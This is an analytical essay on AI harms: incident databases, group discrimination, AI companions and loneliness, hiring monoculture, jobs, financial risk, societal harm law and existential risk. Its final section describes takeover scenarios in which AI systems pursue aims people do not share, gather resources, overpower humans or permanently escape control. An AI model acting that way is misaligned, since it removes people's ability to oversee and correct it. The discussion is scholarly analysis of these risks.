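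Better ratings would not make the sample representative. The Tracker depends on voluntary reports, so it has the same bias as the database towards English-language news and whatever the database's editors have recently searched for. It also rates one incident at a time, so it misses diffuse harms such as job displacement. If 10,000 firms each replaced one translator with AI, 10,000 people would lose their jobs, but probably none of the dismissals would appear in the news as an AI incident. A lack of severe incidents in a category is therefore weak evidence that AI is doing little harm of that type.

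### When a whole group suffers the same harm

A harm can reach thousands of people and still be micro-level. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) from more than 20,000 victims, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The alleged harm is micro-level because it consists of separate losses, averaging roughly US$1,400 per victim, and Taiwan's economy could easily absorb the total.

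Discrimination is harder to sort because the victims suffer as members of a group. Hoffmann and Frase describe a risk prediction system the Dutch tax authority used to detect welfare fraud. It wrongly flagged thousands of families for cheating on childcare benefits, and the authority stopped their payments and pushed many into debt. The system also treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk, so it flagged immigrant families disproportionately. The debts are tangible harms to individual families, and the unequal treatment is an intangible harm to immigrant families as a group.

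Sometimes the harmed group can be identified but not the individual victims. Suppose a company uses AI to choose whom to lay off, and it selects 10% of the staff who are at work but 30% of the 500 who are on protected leave. At the 10% rate, 50 people on leave would have lost their jobs, but 150 did.

500 × 30% − 500 × 10% = 150 − 50 = 100

About 100 people lost their jobs because they were on leave, but it may be impossible to tell which of the 150 they were. Each would struggle to prove the link that CSET's framework requires, although the link is clear for the group. An investigator who looked at one dismissal at a time could miss the harm.

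These cases stay at the micro level unless they grow large enough to set back a whole society or also cause what Smuha calls societal harm. The Dutch case is borderline. The families' debts are a micro-level harm, but if people across the country stopped trusting the tax authority to treat them fairly, that would be a separate, macro-level harm.

### AI companions and loneliness

Linking AI to a harm is especially hard when the harm is psychological. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship or emotional support. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) describes a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more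 loneliness.

The researchers said they could not tell from their findings whether AI companions make young people lonely, whether lonely people are more likely to turn to AI, or whether something else in their lives leads to both.

A made-up example shows how the last explanation could work. Among 1,000 teenagers, 200 have no adult they trust. Of these 200, 50% are lonely and 50% use an AI companion. Of the other 800, 10% are lonely and 20% use a companion. In this example, using a companion has no effect on loneliness in either group.

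| | Companion users | Lonely users | Non-users | Lonely non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trusted adult (200) | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Trusted adult (800) | 160 | 16 | 640 | 64 |
| Total | 260 | 66 (25%) | 740 | 114 (15%) |

Loneliness is more common among companion users (25%) than among non-users (15%), even though the companions have not made anyone lonely. The difference arises because teenagers without a trusted adult are more likely both to be lonely and to use a companion.

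Home life and other relationships may matter in this way. In the Gallup survey, young people who had none of the kinds of friendship it covered were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. A local news report, *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), describes an international study that linked young people's wellbeing more strongly to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to their online habits.

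Following the same people over time can show which change came first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a review on an app company's website, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Heavier use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more, so chatbot use and loneliness could each increase the other. But a third factor could still affect both. For example, someone whose relationship is breaking down might start using a chatbot weeks before reporting loneliness.

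An experiment that assigns people at random can largely rule out such factors. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if abstaining had no effect). They also spent more time with people, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to AI.

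This is good evidence that ordinary use of AI can affect loneliness, but it does not settle the question about companions. About 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. They described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI, so the benefit may have come from those contacts. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, so some may have made more effort to see people.

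Even an experiment on young companion users would mainly measure an average effect. Suppose a companion makes nine users each one point less lonely on some scale and a tenth user nine points lonelier. The average effect is zero, but the tenth user has still suffered a micro-level harm.

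## Macro-level risks to economies, institutions and society

Macro-level harm can be additive or emergent. An additive harm is the sum of many micro-level harms, such as 300,000 clerks losing their jobs to AI. An emergent harm exists only at the level of a whole economy, institution or society. For example, once fake recordings are common, a minister recorded taking a bribe can dismiss the genuine recording as a fake. Voters then lose a way of holding ministers to account, and counting the people deceived by fakes would not reveal that loss.

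One event can cause both kinds of harm. The clerks' lost jobs are an additive harm, but clerks without wages also spend less, so shops and restaurants that never used AI may lay off staff too.

### Ten employers and one hiring model

Hiring provides a simple numerical example of emergence. Suppose that 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and that each employer's screening software wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, so that one employer's mistake about a person makes another's no more likely, the chance that all ten reject the same person is one in ten billion:

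(1/10)¹⁰ = 1/10,000,000,000

If all ten employers use the same model, it makes the same mistakes for each of them, so one applicant in ten is wrongly rejected by all ten. The table shows how many of the 1,000 applicants would, on average, receive each number of wrongful rejections.

| Wrongful rejections per applicant | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 349 | 900 |
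| 1 | 387 | 0 |
| 2 | 194 | 0 |
| 3 | 57 | 0 |
| 4 to 9 | 13 | 0 |
| 10 | Almost none | 100 |
| Total wrongful rejections | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The average error is the same in both cases. An auditor who inspected any one employer would find that it wrongly rejected 100 of 1,000 people, but could not tell which column of the table that employer belonged to.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls the result, in which the same people succeed or fail everywhere, "outcome homogenization". Shutting a hundred people out of ten companies would still be a micro-level harm, even though the pattern emerges from many separate decisions, but shutting out a tenth of a country's qualified workers would be a macro-level one.

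### Evidence from real applicants

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company whose online games measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to pick out applicants who played like current staff.

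The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all, and among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every decision had been independent and had the average rejection rate, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%:

0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03

0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.0002

This calculation is rough because some jobs are harder to get than others. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's rejection rate and still found significantly more people rejected everywhere than would be expected if rejections were independent.

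Bommasani and colleagues then compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections in that experiment were consistent with independent decisions. Bommasani and colleagues suggest the difference may come from having one company screen everybody. But the made-up applicants were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, so ten human recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics study did not test whether the games predict performance at work, so nobody knows how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

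Complete monoculture was rare. Only 42 models served more than one company, and very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers. When pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to jobs connected with their earlier choices, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

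Pooled data can also hide harm. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators begin to suspect discrimination when this ratio falls below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues then checked each job separately and found that the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 in about 11% of the jobs with enough data.

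### Whether a shared model costs jobs

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a shared algorithm need not leave more people unemployed, because if the number of vacancies is fixed, an employer that rejects one person hires somebody else. Its smallest example has three candidates and two firms with one job each. If the firms share a ranking, any given candidate comes last, and so gets no job, in two of the six possible orders. If each firm has its own ranking, that candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is the same proportion.

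2/6 = 12/36 = 1/3

One person ends up without a job either way. The table of ten employers therefore does not predict unemployment, since it assumes that employers reject a fixed share of applicants rather than fill a fixed number of jobs. But a shared model could still keep the same people out of work for years, and long unemployment damages finances and health. This is less likely if employers change their models regularly, as Hedden and Raghavan say they do.

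Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Ten firms that share a model get one assessment of each applicant instead of ten. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can lower the average quality of hiring decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any method the firms would have used alone. This is because a second firm that picks from the same list repeats the first firm's mistakes. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes earlier work in which a shared algorithm made firms worse off but could make applicants better off on average.

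### Interests that belong to a whole society

The hiring example still harms particular applicants, whereas what Smuha calls societal harm damages an interest everyone shares. If a biased facial recognition system leads police to stop innocent people of colour, it also harms white residents it never scans, because they share the interest in equal treatment. Compensating everyone wrongly stopped might repair the individual and collective harm, but the societal harm would continue if the police kept using the system.

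Smuha also uses elections as an example. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to build profiles of voters and target them with political messages. A voter who agreed to share her data may have no complaint. But a campaign can use what it learns from her to target people who shared nothing, and the election result affects everyone.

The rule of law can suffer when officials rely on AI to apply legal rules. Suppose a benefits office buys a system that decides who qualifies for disability payments. Its developers have to translate the law into software, and the officials who sign the decisions may be unable to tell whether the translation is right. If they also have a backlog of 10,000 cases, they check each one only as a formality. A wrongful refusal harms the individual claimant, but there is also a societal harm because nobody in the office can properly answer for its decisions,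 which matters even to people who never claim a benefit.

Smuha notes that such harms often take a long time to appear and usually come from repetition, so they are hard to trace to a cause. Many people may have contributed, including developers of different components, staff who use the system and other institutions that adopt it.

### Why individual complaints fail

Most legal remedies depend on an injured person going to court. Smuha identifies three reasons this works badly for societal harm. Suppose an app company sells data on 5 million users to a political campaign, which uses it to send them misleading messages.

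The "knowledge gap problem" is that most users will never find out why they saw a particular message, and even those who suspect a reason may be unable to prove it.

The "threshold problem" is that each person's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit. No user would spend $5,000 on a lawyer to win $20, even if the awards to all users would total $100 million.

The "egocentrism problem" is that when users agree to share their data in return for a free app, the bargain may be sensible for each of them, but it ignores everyone else's interest in a fair election.

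A class action, in which many people sue together, could overcome the threshold problem, but it would do little about consent. The $100 million would compensate users for the misuse of their data but would not repair the harm to the election.

### Remedies from environmental law

Smuha looks to European environmental law for better remedies, because pollution raises similar difficulties. A factory's smoke may do little measurable harm to any one resident, and it can affect people in other countries or not yet born. So governments don't rely only on residents willing to sue.

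Under Smuha's proposals, the benefits office would have to assess the system's likely effects on rights, democracy and the rule of law before buying it, and publish the assessment for public comment. A public agency would then monitor how such systems affect society over time, much as the European Environment Agency monitors air and water. Members of the public would have the right to get information about the system, take part in the decision and challenge it in court if the office skipped these steps. They would not have to prove that the system had harmed them personally.

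The comparison with pollution has limits, as Smuha acknowledges, because no instrument can measure the rule of law the way inspectors can measure oil in a river. The proposals also suit public bodies better than private companies, which have legitimate secrets to protect. Smuha still suggests extending the proposals to social media platforms that have become part of public life.

### Thirteen categories of systemic risk

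*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) sorts large-scale risks from AI into 13 categories: control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. It draws on 86 documents, selected from 1,781 found in academic databases. It also lists 50 sources of these risks, such as unclear responsibility and the difficulty of noticing gradual harm.

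The review uses "systemic risk" in the broad sense of EU law, so the term covers more than failures that spread through connected systems. Its categories also differ in type. "Governance" refers to failures to manage the other risks, and "control" includes AI systems acting against human interests, which could be existential. The researchers recorded what others had written without judging whether it was plausible, so the list can't be used to judge how likely any of these harms are. The economy, power and information are easier to examine than most of the other categories because some evidence about them already exists.

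### Jobs and wages

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no sign of widespread job losses in payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations.

A gap of 19% does not mean that 19% of the jobs disappeared. Suppose each group starts with 100,000 workers. The less exposed group grows to 105,000 and the more exposed group shrinks to 85,000:

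85,000 / 105,000 ≈ 0.81

The gap is 19%, although the exposed group lost only 15% of its jobs. It arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, and they adjusted the number of jobs rather than base pay. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The researchers call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI was the cause.

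Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in summer 2026 compared with either earlier summers or other groups of workers. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café counts towards the gap in exposed occupations but is not unemployed.

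Larger job-loss figures in the news need similar care. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its pre-pandemic rate. Many of these missing jobs never existed, and the researchers who made the estimate say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, including about 1,200 in October 2026. That count excludes people never hired and may include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, compares the layoffs with 319,000 data-centre construction jobs, though a laid-off copywriter cannot easily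 become an electrician.

Productivity figures are ambiguous too, because productivity can rise without any increase in output. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an analysis in which productivity growth in three industries that use AI heavily rose from 2.2% to 5.0% after 2022. But if ten people produce 100 reports a week and their employer dismisses two of them without losing any output, productivity also rises, from 10 reports per person to 12.5.

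Forecasts of job losses are much gloomier than the measurements. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about one worker in 11, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Most of the layoffs would likely come during a recession, because companies have usually put off automation layoffs until downturns. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since said he expected more displacement by now than has happened.

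If Goldman is right about recessions, the small effects so far are weak evidence about the next one. The same assumption makes its forecast hard to test before then. Some sceptics doubt that the layoffs are merely delayed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that they think managers keep staff for reasons that have little to do with output.

### Financial stability

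Investment in AI, as well as its use, can threaten the financial system. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Financial Policy Committee called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the global financial system had become more likely to spread to another.

In a hypothetical case of circular financing, a chip maker lends $10 billion to an AI company, which spends it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales, and its share price rises. If the AI company then fails, the chip maker loses both its loan and a customer, and pension funds that hold the chip maker's shares lose money even if they avoided investing in the AI company.

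Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The chance of a crisis is a matter of judgement and depends partly on whether AI will earn enough to repay its investors. The Bank found that, so far, AI investment had supported global growth, trouble in one market had spread little to others, and the UK financial system had been resilient.

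The Bank was also concerned about banks and other firms depending on the same technologies and providers. As with the ten employers, a fault in a shared system would affect all its users at once. A crash in AI bonds would be different, because investors could lose billions even if every AI system worked as intended. The CSET framework for recording incidents requires a direct link between a harm and an AI system's behaviour, so such a crash might not qualify.

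### Concentration of power

A company's market share is easier to measure than its power. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used hiring algorithms from a single company, HireVue, as of May 2023. A change in HireVue's software could therefore affect who gets interviews across much of the US economy. These figures don't show whether HireVue could use its position to make governments or competitors do what it wants.

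*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade, a government agency, argues that AI may shift competition from price and quality towards control over what people see. For example, a shopping platform might use AI to rank products by how likely each customer is to buy them, and a small furniture maker might drop from the first page of results to the fifth and lose most of its orders. The platform would have broken no law and no customer would have bought an unsafe product, but if every large platform ranked products this way, small firms across Europe might struggle to reach buyers. In an interview with the agency, Heidi Lund, who wrote the analysis, compared such rankings to non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to trade other than customs duties.

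This is more a forecast than a finding. The Board acknowledges that there is still little evidence linking AI's influence on behaviour to changes in trade, and it uses market power as an example without trying to measure it.

### Shared information

The Board is mainly concerned about cumulative harm from lawful AI systems. It classes the risks as informational, cognitive or behavioural. A news app that recommends whatever keeps people reading could pose all three. Reliable reports might reach fewer people (informational), readers might gradually become worse at judging what is true (cognitive), and they might spend or vote differently as a result (behavioural). EU rules mostly address illegal content and identifiable harm to individuals, so a regulator would have no reason to act on any single recommendation.

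The Board wants regulators to recognise these risks, enforce existing rules more consistently and get better access to companies' data, but it does not propose new laws. It notes that authorities already assess medicines, food additives and financial products for wider risks without preventing innovation. Platforms are harder to assess than medicines, however, because when nearly everyone in a country uses the same few platforms, researchers can't compare users with a similar unexposed population, as they can with a drug.

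The existing evidence mostly concerns what people see. Tan, a researcher, describes on a London School of Economics blog a study which found that political advertising about climate change in Europe reached far more young users than old ones. Tan suggests that such differences may increase hostility between groups, but the study did not measure how users felt about each other after seeing the advertisements. Research cited by the Board shows that generative AI can produce persuasive misinformation, but this does not show that it has made a whole population worse informed. The Cambridge Analytica case is evidence of an attempt to influence voters and does not by itself establish that any election result changed.

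### Whether societal harm is too vague to regulate

A regulator might object that "societal harm" is too vague to be useful because it has no identifiable victim, people disagree about what society's interests are, and a government could apply the label to any speech it disliked. Some supporters of the concept acknowledge part of this problem. Tan argues that Smuha's distinction between collective and societal harm needs clarifying, and Smuha accepts that something as abstract as the rule of law is hard to measure.

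Tan solves this by defining societal harm as damage to the relationships between people, whereas individual and collective harms affect the people themselves. For example, if two neighbours stop speaking because their news feeds have given them incompatible pictures of the world, their relationship is damaged even if neither has suffered any other harm. The definition works well for trust and polarisation. It works less well for the benefits office, where the problem is that officials no longer understand their own decisions, although one could describe that as damage to the relationship between citizens and the state.

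Smuha proposes breaking an abstract interest into parts that people can measure, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. At the benefits office, an inspector could record how often officials overrule the system, how many appeals succeed and whether claimants receive reasons they can understand. If the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 5% to 20% after the office introduced the system, the inspector would have good reason to investigate, but not proof that the system was at fault, since a change in the law or a new legal aid scheme could have the same effect.

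In a more precise example from the hiring research, Bommasani and colleagues measured an emergent effect by comparing the number of applicants whom every employer rejected with the number expected if employers decided independently. The calculation is simple, but it was possible only because pymetrics provided records that followed the same applicants across employers. Access to data was a bigger obstacle here than the definition.

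Vagueness matters more for some kinds of regulation than for others. A law that fined companies for "harming society" would be unfair, because companies could not know in advance what the law prohibited. A duty to publish an assessment or share data is much easier to define, since an inspector can check compliance without first deciding how much harm is too much.

Familiar economic measures also depend on choices about what to count. Official US unemployment figures generally leave out people who want a job but have not looked for one in the past four weeks. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the unemployment rate among recent graduates rose by nearly two percentage points, even though the number of graduates without jobs was unchanged.

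## Existential risks and how they differ from global catastrophes

An existential catastrophe is a loss from which humanity as a whole could never recover. Economic crashes and elections won by deceit are different, because an economy can recover and voters can remove a government. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life too early, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

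Greaves considers the two definitions essentially equivalent. Ord does not mention extinction separately because an extinct species has no potential left. He also intends the loss to be permanent, though his definition omits the word. Both philosophers use "humanity" broadly, so it would not in itself be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that biologists classed them as a new species. Extinction is also not always an existential catastrophe. The universe will eventually become unable to support life, and if humanity had realised much of its potential by then, Bostrom would call that a success.

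Both definitions require the loss to be permanent and drastic, but neither mentions a number of deaths, so an existential catastrophe could kill everyone or happen without any deaths.

### Parfit's comparison

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the reverse.

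With today's population of about 8 billion, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion people and leave 80 million. The 100% war would kill those 80 million too, raising the death toll by only about 1%. But after the 99% war, the survivors could have descendants. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in about 460 years. Even at 0.1% a year, it would take about 4,600 years, and Parfit expected the Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years.

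Bostrom uses Parfit's figure to estimate what extinction would cost. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, the number of future lives is:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years / 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

That is more than a million times the number of people the 99% war would kill. The comparison depends on treating it as a loss when future people are never born. Someone who cares only about people already alive would see the last 1% as 80 million more deaths, terrible but far fewer than the 7.92 billion before them.

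### The boundary with global catastrophe

The usual rule of thumb for a global catastrophe comes from a 2016 report by the Global Challenges Foundation and Oxford's Global Priorities Project. According to ScienceAlert, the rule covers events that would kill about a tenth of the world's population (now about 800 million people) "or have a comparable impact". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Averting Global Catastrophe* contrasts this threshold with Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of 10 million deaths.

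The choice of threshold affects how real events are classified. Grey and Segerie use a threshold of a tenth of humanity, but one of their historical examples is the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, or roughly 3% to 6% of the people alive at the time. That meets only the lower threshold. Neither threshold marks the start of the existential level, because people might still be able to rebuild after a disaster that killed far more than a tenth of humanity.

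| Imaginary case | Immediate deaths | Can humanity recover? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus designed with AI kills half of humanity, and the survivors rebuild over several centuries | 4 billion | Yes | Macro (global catastrophe) |
| The same virus kills half of humanity, and civilisation never returns | 4 billion | No | Existential |
| AI systems take control of the world peacefully, and people never regain any say in their future | None | No | Existential |

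Permanence alone is not enough, because the loss must also be drastic. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on how to improve the long-term future, gives an example in which terrorists could soon have weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the chance of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If an undamaged future is worth 100, the expected values are:

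Without the world government: 99% × 100 = 99

With the world government: 100% × 95 = 95

The damage the world government does is permanent but too mild to be existential, yet in this example it is worse than the existential risk the government removes.

### Four outcomes and how AI might cause them

The four main existential outcomes from AI are extinction, collapse without recovery, permanent loss of human control, and lasting global tyranny. Ord treats the last two as forms of "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible state. Bostrom's categories depend partly on whether civilisation reaches "technological maturity", meaning capabilities close to the highest physically achievable.

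| Outcome | Ord's category | Bostrom's category |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Extinction | Human extinction |
| Collapse without recovery | Unrecoverable collapse | Permanent stagnation |
| Permanent loss of human control | Unrecoverable dystopia | Flawed realisation, if AI brings technology to maturity but wastes its potential |
| Lasting global tyranny | Unrecoverable dystopia | Permanent stagnation if the regime blocks new technology; otherwise flawed realisation |

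Bostrom's fourth category, "subsequent ruination", covers civilisations that reach maturity in good condition and are ruined later. He thinks people today can do little about this risk except help civilisation reach maturity safely.

In Bostrom's 2002 example of extinction, someone asks a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem. The system turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The mistake was giving the system a goal that left out everything else people care about. For this to happen, the system would need an enormous intellectual advantage, some way to turn that advantage into physical power, and a goal that nobody corrected in time.

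Other routes to existential catastrophe do not require superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* describes a computer virus with limited AI that takes over billions of autonomous robots. This assumes that dangerous robots will be that common and that one attack could work on many different models. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, mentions people using AI to design biological weapons. This would require a less capable AI, but the weapon would have to be extremely lethal to cause extinction, since a disease that killed 99.9% of people would still leave 8 million survivors.

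Turchin and Denkenberger point out that a computer virus could cause a global catastrophe by infecting only a few computers if those computers controlled nuclear weapons. The resulting war might destroy civilisation without wiping out the human species. Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who proposes that a collapse would be permanent has to explain what would prevent recovery.

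One possible explanation is that each new civilisation would reinvent the same dangerous technology and collapse again. The technology would have to destroy civilisation every time without ever killing everyone, even though later societies might learn from earlier failures. This is hard to sustain for long. If each new civilisation had a 90% chance of collapsing in this way, the chance of 50 such collapses in a row would be about half a per cent:

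0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

The cycle would probably end in either lasting recovery or extinction. According to research cited by Grey and Segerie, irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Of the four outcomes, it has the weakest causal link to AI.

**Permanent loss of human control.** 80,000 Hours argues that AI could replace people in the most economically valuable work, including AI research. Better AI would then speed up the research that produces still better AI. Companies might run thousands to hundreds of millions of copies of a system that can do an engineer's job. If these systems already held crucial roles in the economy and pursued aims people did not share, they would have a better chance of gathering the resources to overpower people.

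The argument assumes that AI can do nearly all of this work, that the feedback is too fast for human oversight to keep up, and that some powerful systems will develop harmful aims. The loss is existential only if people also cannot regain control later, but it need not involve any deaths. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that creates a nearly worthless future but conserves human beings, much as people conserve giant pandas.

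A group could also use AI to establish a lasting global tyranny. Dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, and dictators eventually die. AI could do the work of all these people, so a strike or mutiny would no longer threaten the regime. The regime would still have to defeat or absorb every rival state, settle who rules next, and keep its AI systems obedient. Loss-of-control scenarios involve AI systems that disobey, so making AI follow its owner's orders could reduce that risk while increasing the risk of tyranny.

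### Disagreement about humanity's potential

Whether humanity has lost its potential depends partly on what would make its future good. Many people would call it a triumph if a peaceful world of a billion people lasted a billion years at roughly today's level of technology. Bostrom would class such a world as permanent stagnation, because a more advanced civilisation could spread through space and create far more than its 10¹⁶ lives, perhaps 10⁵² if minds can run on computers.

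AI successors raise a similar problem. Greaves argues that AI replacing humans as the dominant form of life need not be a catastrophe, provided that the successors were also intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences that are good or bad for them). Bostrom describes a version in which the machines are not conscious and could build a rich civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it. Two people could therefore agree on every physical detail of an AI takeover but disagree about whether it was existential.

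Some people reject the value judgement behind the category. The New York Review of Books called Ord's case for caring about the long-term future incomplete, and noted that he once took comfort in thinking that humanity's destruction might not be bad, since merely possible people cannot suffer. Greaves notes that others would welcome extinction because of what humans do to animals. Restricting the category to extinction would avoid most of the disagreement, since people can identify extinction without agreeing on what makes life worthwhile, but it would leave out permanent tyranny. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, concentrates on extinction and describes some of the other dystopian scenarios as "more esoteric".

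Bostrom replies that some judgements are uncontroversial. For example, almost everyone would agree that humanity had failed if a few people lived miserably in a ruined environment while powerful technology lay unused. Where people are unsure, he recommends keeping options open, because a civilisation that survives with its freedom and judgement intact can still discover what is worth doing.

That is a strong reason to prevent extinction or a permanent dictatorship, since both remove nearly every later choice. It is less helpful for deciding whether to hand the world over to AI successors. Doing so might be irreversible, but Bostrom also thinks permanently ruling out any transformation of human nature could be an existential catastrophe.

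### Uncertain permanence

No one can observe that a regime lasts forever. Greaves's expected-loss definition deals with this by using the chance that a loss will be permanent, but this makes it hard to say when the catastrophe happens. In Greaves's "Secret lock-in" case, a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI. Only its inner circle knows that nobody can ever overthrow it, and a resistance movement remains hopeful.

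Suppose the resistance reasonably puts its chance of eventual victory at 90%. If the future is worth 100 after a victory and nothing otherwise, its expected value is 90. The resistance then learns that it cannot win, and the expected value falls to zero. On a simple version of the expected-loss definition, this discovery is the existential catastrophe, even though it changed only what people knew.

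Greaves suggests asking what an event would bring about, instead of what learning of it would reveal. By this test, the catastrophe was the takeover and not the discovery, because the takeover made the regime permanent. This dates the catastrophe correctly, though people living through it might still be unable to recognise it.

Greaves prefers to measure humanity's "potential" by weighing each possible future by its probability. If potential instead meant the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling would leave it intact, because that future could still happen.

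Practical decisions may not require certainty. People have to act on what they know at the time, as they did with the first atomic bomb test.

### Learning without a precedent

Ord concludes that existential risks require foresight instead of trial and error. Engineers learned to make aircraft safer partly by investigating crashes, but nobody would be left to investigate human extinction, and people already under a permanent tyranny could not use its lessons to prevent it.

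For natural disasters, humanity's long survival provides some evidence. Our species is about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of surviving this long would be about two in a billion:

0.99²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000002

The true risk from nature is therefore probably much lower, although the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks because only survivors can do the calculation. No similar record exists for advanced AI.

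Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, but he says most serious existential risks have no such precedent. Near-misses can also reveal weak safeguards. Ord describes the Soviet submarine B-59, which US warships were trying to force to the surface with small depth charges during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Its captain, who could not contact Moscow and thought war might have begun, ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three Soviet submarines nearby, the agreement of those two officers would have been enough to fire. B-59 also needed the consent of the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard and refused.

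The incident shows that a decision with enormous consequences could depend on one exhausted crew and a chance staffing assignment, though it does not show that a nuclear war would have caused an existential catastrophe. Near-misses with AI can likewise reveal a faulty safeguard without showing how much damage would have followed or whether it would have been permanent.

### Vast suffering and loss of purpose

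Suffering risks, or s-risks, are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in history. Grey and Segerie treat them as a special class of existential risk and describe one scenario in which trillions of sentient artificial minds do computational work in terrible conditions. Turchin and Denkenberger leave s-risks out of their classification, which covers only human extinction and the end of civilisation.

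An outcome can fall into one of the two categories without falling into the other. Suppose humans flourish for millions of years because artificial minds suffer on their behalf. Someone who considered only human lives might say that humanity had achieved its potential, but someone who counted every sentient being might consider this future worse than extinction.

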